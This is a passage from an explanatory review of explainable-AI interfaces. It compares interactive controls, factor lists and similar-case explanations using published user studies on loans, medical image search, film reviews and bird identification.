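Suppose the loan screen has a slider that sets the smallest contribution shown. At 0, the applicant sees all three factors. At 2.5, years in job disappears, but the debt ratio and missed payments still contribute 5 and 3 points. Sorting the list alphabetically or opening a note on what counts as a missed payment doesn't change the numbers either, so all three are display controls.

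If the applicant changes the debt ratio to 30, the score falls from 40 to 35, the debt ratio's contribution falls from 5 to 0, and missed payments move to the top of the list. This is a calculation control, and the new list explains the score of an imaginary applicant. Users also change the calculation when they redefine similarity. For example, when the bank doubled the weight on the debt ratio, a different borrower became the nearest neighbour.

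If a filter on past cases just hides some borrowers from a list, it changes only the display. But if the screen also shows the default rate of the borrowers who remain, each filter setting produces a new rate, which becomes less certain as the group shrinks.

### Sorting and filtering for experts

Experts often study a model with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one or two factors change. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw a separate line for each case. In the loan formula, every line would rise by 0.5 points for each percentage point of debt. If the bank added its 4-point penalty for combining high debt with at least two missed payments, some lines would also jump at a debt ratio of 35. A partial dependence plot, which averages over all applicants, would show a smaller jump and would not show that it affects only some of them.

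A model with 80 factors has 80 of these plots for single factors and 3,160 for pairs, which is too many to read. *PDPilot* (2025) presents a tool that ranks and filters them. In one example, a model predicts house prices, and the screen shows 12 plots sorted by importance. Checkboxes filter the plots by factor type, curve shape or factor name. The user has highlighted a cluster of lines in the plot for basement area, and the same houses appear in green in the other plots. Above each plot, a histogram of the highlighted houses overlaps a histogram of the whole dataset, so the user can see how the group differs from the rest.

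According to PDPilot's documentation, the program calculates the plots and their ranking scores before the screen opens, so sorting and filtering don't alter the curves. The PDPilot paper also describes how seven practitioners used the tool to analyse a model. A study of this size can show how experts work with the tool, but it is too small to measure whether the tool improves their understanding.

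Filters can also take users from a summary to single cases. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, built three connected screens for a model that predicts which patients a hospital will admit. A user could start with the patients the model had misclassified, see which medications determined those predictions, and then open the records of patients who shared the same explanation.

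Interpretability tools do not always help experts, however. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The experiment tested access to interpretability tools in general, so it doesn't show that sorting or filtering caused the errors.

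### Filters and edits compared

One study let the same people try both kinds of control. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, recruited 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, and showed them mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. The explanations were heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and image regions that the model had learned from its training pictures. Each type came in four versions:

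- a static picture
- a picture with a slider that hid the less important parts
- a picture with extra labels or markers that appeared when the user pointed at it
- a picture with menus for editing six parts of the bird, for example changing a red wing to blue, which could change both the prediction and the explanation

Half of the participants said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. Some started with all the parts and removed some, while others added parts gradually. Eighteen participants liked the labels. Half found the edits overwhelming, partly because several things could change at once. Six menus with two options each allow 2⁶ = 64 different birds, but in 61 of the 72 trials with edits, people changed one part at a time and put it back before trying another.

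Even so, 20 of the 24 found the edits useful for understanding how the model reasoned in general, and six used them to work out what a confusing bar chart meant. The four versions did not differ significantly in how well people felt they understood the model, and only the labels were clearly preferred overall to the static picture. These results are ratings and interview comments from people who had about two minutes with each explanation, so they don't show which version taught people the most.

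### Learning by changing the inputs

A larger experiment did test comprehension, and people who could change the inputs understood the algorithm better. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people recruited online to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme. The algorithm used a linear formula with 15 attributes to sort applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

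Participants using the interactive versions could change any attribute and see whether the decision changed, while those using the static versions could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of the versions also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The researchers hid the names of the attributes in some questions so that people could not rely on common sense about grades.

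| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Interactive, without bar chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Static, without bar chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people given interactive explanations got about two more answers right and took 4.75 minutes longer. The differences are slightly smaller when each interactive version is compared with its static counterpart, at 1.5 to 1.8 answers and a little over four minutes. People who used the interactive versions also felt they understood the algorithm better. Trust was about the same in all five groups, and there was no sign that the benefit depended on education or technical skill.

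Some of the improvement may come from looking answers up. People used the interfaces while answering, so those with an interactive version could try out the change a question asked about. That is still useful in practice. For example, a refused loan applicant could find out that they would get the loan if they had no missed payments.

Several differences might explain why changing the inputs worked here but overwhelmed people in the bird study. Participants here had as much time as they wanted, and the formula was simple. Those without the bar chart had only the decision to follow, whereas editing a bird could change the picture, the prediction and the explanation together. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest allowing only one edit at a time and limiting the number of possible edits.

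### Letting doctors redefine similarity

Other controls change what counts as a similar case. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A neural network represents each image as a list of 128 numbers, and SMILY shows the past images whose numbers are closest to those of the image being searched, along with their diagnoses. A pathologist may care about the shape of one gland, but the network responds to everything in the picture, so SMILY has three ways to refine a search.

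The first is to crop the image, which makes the chosen region the new query. The second is to pick good examples from the results. The program averages their lists of numbers and searches again from that average, ignoring the original image. The third is a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands. To build it, pathologists mark which images contain the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction, V, that separates those images from others. Moving the slider to +0.5 changes the query q to

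q′ = q + 0.5 × V

and the program then finds the nearest neighbours of q′. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set of labels did.

To test the tools, two pathologists rated how strongly the wanted feature appeared in the results on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Cropping raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, picking examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and the sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. The sliders sometimes brought in other features too. For example, the slider for fused glands, at its highest setting, returned some images of harmless tissue with small dots that looked similar.

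Twelve other pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary grid of similar images for the other three. They rated SMILY's results as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 compared with 3.7 out of 7) and said it took less effort (2.8 compared with 3.3). They also rated it higher on two components of trust, capability (6.0 compared with 4.7) and benevolence (5.8 compared with 2.6). All 12 preferred it. But neither their accuracy (p = 0.55) nor their confidence in the diagnosis (p = 0.7) differed significantly between the two tools, and Cai and colleagues say that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

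The controls gave pathologists a way to test the search, while the ordinary grid only let them turn to the next page. When a result surprised them, they wondered whether the program was wrong or had detected something they had missed. Some cropped out the part of the image they suspected was skewing the results and searched again.

### Filtering by what the user finds relevant

A program can also learn which factors a user considers relevant and play down the rest. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME picked out the ten words that most affected the model's judgement, and the screen highlighted them. In the first experiment, with 118 participants, one group saw these highlights unchanged. A second group first wrote down the words they found important in ten sample reviews. A third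 group first marked which of the highlighted words they agreed with in the same reviews.

A small model used these answers to predict which words each person would find relevant in new reviews, and the screen greyed out the other highlights. LIME's scores did not change, so the control affected only the display. An ordinary cut-off selects factors by score, whereas this control selects them by the reader's predicted opinion.

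Everyone then judged 20 reviews, half of which the AI had got wrong. People who had given their own input found the AI more useful but the work more mentally demanding. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or in how often they followed the AI's mistakes (p = 0.06), though the people who had written down their own words tended to do worst on both. They had named only 11 different words on average, compared with 52 in the group that marked the AI's highlights, and none of their ten most common choices pointed to a negative review. As a result, in one positive review that the AI misjudged, words such as "this" and "to" stayed highlighted as signs of a negative opinion.

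In a second experiment, 161 people gave no input, but some saw highlights filtered by the majority view of the people who had marked the AI's words in the first experiment. On randomly chosen reviews, filtering raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that people followed from 44.4% to 31.5%. Filtering seems to have helped by removing misleading words. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%.

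Results did not improve on the 20 reviews from the first experiment, where two reviews had caused most of the errors, so the two experiments can't show whether other people's input works better than one's own. They do suggest that control itself makes people like a system more, because the AI did not seem more useful when other people did the filtering.

Filtering by relevance can also hide a model's flaws. If a model treats "this" as a sign of a bad review, it has learned something wrong, just as the newsgroup classifier had when it relied on "Posting". Greying the word out rather than deleting it keeps the evidence on the screen. For people looking for errors, Lai and colleagues propose the opposite filter, which would emphasise factors the user finds surprising.

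### Filtering until the result suits

The main objection to all these controls is that people may keep adjusting them until the explanation supports what they already believe. Chance alone can easily produce such an explanation. Suppose 45% of borrowers like the applicant default, and each filter setting leaves four of them. A group of four will include at most one defaulter 39% of the time. Someone who tries three settings that select different borrowers has a 77% chance of finding at least one such group, and may stop and conclude that the default rate is 25% or lower. Real groups would usually overlap, which reduces the chance, but trying more settings can only increase it.

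SMILY's search by example carries a similar risk. If a pathologist suspects a grade of cancer and picks images of that grade, the next search uses those images instead of the patient's own, so it will probably return more of the same grade whatever the patient has. Yet some pathologists were reassured when more similar images turned up under the diagnosis they suspected. One worried about putting too much personal interpretation into the sliders. Cai and colleagues recognise the risk of confirmation bias but found no evidence of worse decisions.

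Some tools let users choose how to score the factors. *TRIVEA* (Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) describes one that explains rankings such as university league tables. Users pick a range of ranks and see which attributes matter most within it. The designers compared two scoring methods, found that they did not always agree, and left the choice to the user. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, people asked to choose between conflicting factor lists often preferred the one that fitted their intuition, so letting users choose the scoring method could encourage them to do the same. Yuan and colleagues evaluated their tool with usage scenarios and experts' comments, which can't show whether this happens.

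The one-sided word lists in the film experiment show that people's input can be biased even when they have no stake in the result. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that users might keep editing an image until the explanation matches their preconceptions. But neither study measured whether people stop once they see an answer they like. To find out, researchers could record people's opinions beforehand, log every setting they try, and compare the result they choose with the ones they rejected.

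Interfaces can make selective filtering easier to notice. The bank could show "4 of 1,000 borrowers" next to every rate, and keep the result of its standard filter on the screen while the user tries others. It could always include the closest borrower who repaid and the closest who defaulted. SMILY has a related option that groups results by diagnosis, which suits pathologists who want to check what else a sample could be. Cai and colleagues suggest pointing out refinements the user has not tried, and alerting the user when a change strengthens the evidence for a diagnosis they are not currently focusing on.

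There is little evidence for these measures. Panigrahi and colleagues' interviews led them to recommend a good default view, but they did not test one. Cai and colleagues did not test their two suggestions, and they evaluated SMILY as a whole, so the effect of grouping by diagnosis is unknown. Neither study compared screens with and without a count of excluded cases. The film experiments compared greyed-out words with full highlighting, but not with deleting the words. A count and a fixed default view still seem sensible, because they are easy to add and leave users free to explore. Alerts are riskier, because the program may misidentify which evidence the user is neglecting, which could distract a doctor from the right diagnosis.

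## Whether factor lists or similar cases help more

Several experiments have compared factor lists with similar cases directly, and neither has been consistently better. The more recent ones found little difference. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or refused loans, most of them with an AI's advice, and neither form significantly improved their accuracy. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people were asked to identify birds, and neither form beat the AI's answer on its own.

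Some earlier studies found that one kind of explanation helped more, but they disagreed about which. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen and colleagues found that 26 people made better decisions with similar cases. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, found that factor contributions helped more, at least on a subject people knew something about. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that similar cases helped people check an AI's labels for everyday objects but made them worse at checking its labels for dog breeds. Their factor explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that counted most.

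| Study | Task | Participants | What they saw | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cau and Spano | Approve or refuse eight loans | 288 in six groups | SHAP bar chart, three neighbours with the AI's predictions for them, two other kinds of explanation, advice alone, or no AI | Accuracy: no significant benefit from either form |
| Casolin and colleagues | Name the bird in 12 photographs | 274 in four groups | SHAP highlights, two unlabelled neighbours, both, or the AI's answer alone | Final accuracy: 65.5%, 65.4%, 63.4% and 66.9% |
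| Chen and colleagues | Does this person earn over $50,000? | 13 | LIME bar chart, or two neighbours with true outcomes and the AI's predictions | Accuracy: 60.6% with factors, 71.1% with cases, 61.1% without AI |
| Chen and colleagues | Guess a profession from a biography | 13 | LIME word highlights, or two neighbours as above | Accuracy: 64.4% with factors, 71.2% with cases, 60.0% without AI |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Is the AI's label for this object right? | 161 | The AI's confidence, alone or with a heatmap or three neighbours from the class it named | Accuracy: 72.4% with confidence alone, 72.6% or 73.9% with heatmaps, 76.1% with cases |
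| Nguyen and colleagues | Is the AI's label for this dog breed right? | 159 | As above | Accuracy: 61.7% with confidence alone, 60.6% or 56.7% with heatmaps, 57.2% with cases |
| Wang and Yin | Will this defendant reoffend? Is this forest mainly spruce or fir? | 782 and 561 | Factor contributions, neighbours, two other kinds of explanation, or none | Understanding and appropriate trust: contributions did best on reoffending |

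In all of these studies, participants were in the position of the loan officer, judging a case with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The results don't show which form of explanation would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

### Whether the cases show true outcomes

The "similar cases" in these studies contained very different information, which probably explains much of the conflict between their results. For each similar case, Chen and colleagues showed both the true outcome and the AI's prediction, so participants could see whether the AI had been right. An ordinary factor list describes how a model reached its prediction but doesn't show how often the model is right about similar cases.

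Suppose the bank's system predicts that an applicant will repay, and the screen shows two past borrowers with almost the same record. The system predicted that they would repay too, but both defaulted. A loan officer then has good reason to doubt the new prediction, even without knowing how the system works.

Chen and colleagues' results show that errors on both neighbours were a strong warning that the AI was wrong. Participants made 78 decisions with similar cases when the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both neighbours, and participants correctly overruled it 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. The warning also raised no false alarms, because the AI had never been wrong about both neighbours in the 130 decisions where it was right.

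When the AI was wrong, participants were right in only 16 of 78 decisions with factor lists, compared with 34 of 78 with similar cases. When the AI was right, they were right in 114 of 130 decisions with either kind of explanation. Part of the gap when the AI was wrong existed before participants saw its advice. They had first judged every case without the AI, and had been right in 31 of the 78 decisions they later made with factor lists and 38 of the 78 they later made with similar cases. The wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct decisions by 15 with factor lists and by 4 with similar cases.

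The other studies gave people less of this information. Cau and Spano labelled the neighbours with the AI's predictions but not with the actual outcomes. If a model makes the same mistake about a group of borrowers, three neighbours from that group will all appear to confirm the mistake. People who saw the AI's advice followed it 73% and 85% of the time in the two cases where it was confident but wrong.

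Wang and Yin used only neighbours that the model had predicted correctly, one with each prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest that this removed the warning that wrongly predicted neighbours can give, and that its absence may explain why Wang and Yin found no advantage for similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left out the neighbours' labels because they wanted the neighbours to contain about the same information as the SHAP highlights.

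Nguyen and colleagues used only neighbours from the class that the AI had named, so the only sign of a mistake was a visible difference between the neighbours and the picture being classified. This could be enough, as when the AI labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet and the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

The tasks and participants also differed between these studies, so comparing them is not a controlled test. A better test would show people the same neighbours with and without true outcomes. It would also give one group a factor list with a line such as "the system was wrong about both of the most similar past borrowers". If that group did as well as people who saw the cases, the benefit would come from the record of mistakes rather than the cases themselves. None of the studies in the table included this test.

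Chen's study is also too small to settle the question. With similar cases, participants' improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Most participants had experience with machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them consider the explanations more carefully than people usually would.

### How much people already know

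To check a factor list, people have to know which factors ought to matter, and to check a similar case, they have to know which differences between cases are important.

Wang and Yin chose two tasks that differed in how much people knew about the subject. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. According to Cau and Spano's summary, factor contributions helped understanding and appropriate trust more when people had some knowledge of the subject. This makes sense, because most people have a view on whether earlier offences should count towards a prediction of reoffending, but few know which features of the land favour spruce.

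Nguyen and colleagues' results show that people also need knowledge of the subject to use similar cases. Most people can tell everyday objects apart, but similar breeds of dog are much harder to distinguish. When the AI named the wrong breed, the similar cases often showed dogs that looked almost identical to the one in the picture. Ford and Keane's participants had a similar problem with unfamiliar Kannada digits.

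Adversarial pictures also help explain the harm to accuracy on dog breeds. The researchers had made tiny changes to a third of the test pictures to trick the AI into giving a wrong label, and the 57.2% in the table includes these pictures. On them, both heatmaps and similar cases tended to make people agree with the AI's mistakes. On unaltered dog pictures, similar cases were the most useful explanation. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that people shown similar cases would be 82.9% accurate in normal use, compared with 81.1% for the AI alone. Every other group did worse than the AI alone.

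Machine-learning researchers also did better with similar cases than with heatmaps. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on everyday objects with 11 researchers, the six who saw similar cases were 76.7% accurate and the five who saw heatmaps were 68.0% accurate. With so few people, this is weak evidence.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a more general reason why results depend on the task. A program calculates an explanation from the case and the prediction, so someone who could see the whole case and knew exactly how its details relate to the right answer would learn nothing more from it. Real people fall short of this, and an explanation can improve their decisions only by making up for some of what they miss.

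They used this idea to re-analyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the useful information available. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the AI's prediction alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and two neighbours raised it by 8 (4 to 11). These intervals overlap too much to show which helped more.

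In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed. The experiment did not include similar cases, but they would have added little if people could already judge the reviews well.

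The same team also analysed chest X-rays and patient records. An ideal decision-maker could learn more about whether a patient had a disease from nearest neighbours alone than from LIME or SHAP alone, but much less from any of them than from the full record. This analysis used simulated human decisions, so it shows what information the explanations contained, not how doctors would use it.

### How often the AI is wrong

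An explanation that makes people follow an AI more often helps them when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong. Casolin and colleagues could separate these effects because participants named each bird before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds.

| Participants saw | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
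|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The two groups that saw similar images took good advice more often than the group with SHAP highlights. They also gave up right answers more often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers combined the two similar-image groups. The effects largely cancelled out, so final accuracy was about the same in every group.

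With a different AI, they might not cancel out. Suppose a loan officer and the bank's system disagree about 40 cases, and the system is right in 30 of them. At the rates in the table, the officer would gain about 13 correct decisions from the system's advice with similar cases and 11 without an explanation. If the system were right in only 10 of the 40, the officer would lose about one correct decision with similar cases and gain about one without an explanation. The same display can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, even if people react to it in the same way.

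Researchers often include extra AI mistakes to study how people respond to them. Chen and colleagues' AI was wrong in 6 of the 16 test cases (38%), but the models were wrong on only 19% of new income data and 25% of new biographies. Assuming people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, these lower error rates would make them 81% accurate on incomes and 76% on biographies with similar cases, and 73% accurate on both with factor lists. Always following the AI would give 81% and 75%. Similar cases would still lead factor lists, though by less than in the experiment, and would have almost no advantage over always following the AI.

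Experiments have also had conflicting results on whether similar cases help people catch an AI's mistakes. Casolin and colleagues report that in a 2024 mushroom-picking study by Christina Humer and colleagues, examples helped people identify wrong advice, while factor contributions had no significant effect. But Cau and Spano report that in their team's earlier stock-trading experiment, when the AI was confident and wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with factor lists.

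The AI's reported confidence may matter more than either kind of explanation. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the odds that people followed the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it reported high confidence. Factor contributions came closer than similar cases to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.035), and counterfactual explanations came closer still (p = 0.015). Neither met the threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of explanation with 286 people in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and also emphasised the benefits of counterfactuals.

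### Predicting the AI and deciding well

The explanation that best helps people predict an AI's answer may not be the one that best helps them reach the right answer themselves.

After the main bird task, Casolin and colleagues asked the same participants to predict the AI's answer for four new pictures. When the AI was wrong and both similar images showed the species it had named, people predicted its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often than with SHAP highlights. Yet the groups with similar images had been the most likely to abandon a right answer when the AI gave bad advice. Two pictures of the same species make it easy to guess which species the AI will name, but they don't show whether that answer is right.

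Similar images could also mislead people about the AI. When the AI was right but only one of the two images showed the species it had named, people predicted its answer 29 points less often than when they saw the corresponding highlights. A study that tested only good examples would have missed this.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested only how well people could predict a model's output, using both text and tables of data. The explanations clearly helped in very few of the tests. LIME helped people predict the model's output for tables, and typical cases helped them predict how the output would change when the input changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

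Buçinca, Lin and colleagues' meal experiments show why tests of prediction or preference can't replace a test of decisions. People preferred similar plates when predicting what the AI would decide but ingredient lists when judging the meals, so a designer who ran only the prediction test would have misjudged what people would like in real use. Those who judged the meals noticed more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar plates, even though they preferred the lists, so asking for their preference would not have been enough either.

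Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which explanation helped them more in Chen and colleagues' study. Eleven participants preferred factor lists, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred factor lists had made better decisions with similar cases. Some liked factor lists because highlights sped up their reading, but the highlights also drew their attention before they had formed their own view. With similar cases, they could look at the new case first.

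This fits Xuan, Small and colleagues' finding that people often understood importance lists but also misread them with confidence. It also means companies can't choose between factor lists and similar cases by asking customers which they like.

### Whether factor lists add anything

Comparing two explanations doesn't show whether either one helps, so some researchers have included placebo explanations, as in the pension experiment.

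Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to decide which of two models would predict Airbnb prices in New York more accurately. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, so the New York model was better. Participants saw a bar chart of important factors for each model. All the charts had the same design, but for some participants the bars were random.

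Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random bars, which served as a placebo. With bars taken directly from two kinds of linear model, they chose correctly 54.2% and 50.9% of the time. Only SHAP beat the placebo, by a modest 6.8 percentage points. On data with 19 numerical factors, its lead was about 3 points. On data that also included categories, such as the type of listing, participants were right 69.5% of the time with SHAP and 60.2% with random bars.

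Random bars can't help anyone recognise a better model, so participants must have used other information. The screen also showed each model's error for one listing, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked the model with the smaller error. That was the right choice in 6 of 10 examples with the extra categories. Without the placebo group, SHAP would have been compared with guessing and would have seemed to add almost 20 points on that data, instead of about 9.

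In a second placebo test, with fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for highlighting the words LIME picked and 8 for showing similar reviews. If an AI is better at a task than the people using it, anything that encourages them to follow it will raise their accuracy. Some of the benefit of all three displays may therefore have come from persuading people to follow the AI, which would be dangerous on tasks where the AI is worse than its users.

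As a control, Nguyen and colleagues tested heatmaps from a separate program that highlighted the main object in each picture without using any information about how the AI had labelled it. On everyday objects, people were 72.1% accurate with these heatmaps and 72.6% accurate with GradCAM, a standard method that does use the AI's calculations. On dog breeds, they were slightly more accurate with the control heatmaps. Information about the AI's reasons seems not to have helped in this task, perhaps because a heatmap often marks the whole object whether the label is right or wrong.

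Tests of similar cases also need placebos, such as randomly chosen cases. In a study by Liu, Tian and colleagues, people classified butterflies and moths better with random examples than with an ordinary network's nearest neighbours. Guo and colleagues' analysis of the hotel review experiment included random highlights but no random reviews, so it can't show whether the choice of reviews mattered.

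Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate the benefits of explanations. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues gave professional fraud analysts explanations from three factor-scoring methods, under conditions close to their normal work. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. An earlier study of the same task, with a simpler set-up, had reached a very different conclusion.

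These negative results match a recent meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, cited by Guo and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the improvement on a visual reasoning task came from the AI's prediction. Added support, such as highlighted factors, written explanations and probabilities, made no significant difference. On a logical reasoning task, however, people did best with explanations written by a language model. A reader can check a written argument for errors step by step, which is rarely possible with a list of factors.

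Factor lists can still be useful. A bank may need one to meet its legal duties, and one may help a developer find a flaw, as the LIME list did for the newsgroup classifier. But adding factor lists to loan officers' screens may not improve the officers' decisions.

### Showing both forms together

The experiments so far offer little support for showing factor lists and similar cases together, even if the two have different strengths. Cau and Spano recommend developing such combinations.

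Casolin and colleagues' combined version put SHAP highlights on the two similar images. People who saw it did no better than those who saw either form alone. Their final accuracy, 63.4%, was the lowest of the four groups, though not significantly so. The researchers suggest that the combination overloaded people because the highlights mostly repeated information already in the images. They contrast this with a study by Robbemond and colleagues where people made more accurate decisions when explanations combined different forms of presentation.

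Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from showing several kinds of explanation at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on house prices and salaries, adding a linear formula to plain comparables also made no significant difference.

A program can also use factor scores to choose better cases without showing the scores. Ford and Keane chose their typical digits this way, with a modest benefit. People have no more to read, but they have to work out for themselves why the program chose those cases.

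Several of Chen's participants wanted the screen to highlight the differences between the new case and its neighbours. Cau and Spano's loan screen did this, but the similar cases it displayed still had no measurable effect on accuracy. Highlighting shows a loan officer where the cases differ, but not how much a difference matters or whether the AI was right about the earlier borrower.

A more promising combination would first show the bank's loan officers a short factor list to explain the score. It would then show the true outcomes of similar borrowers next to the system's predictions for them, to help officers judge how far to trust the system. None of these experiments tested this combination, so the bank would need to compare it with the prediction alone, and with the outcomes alone, before assuming that the factor list helped.
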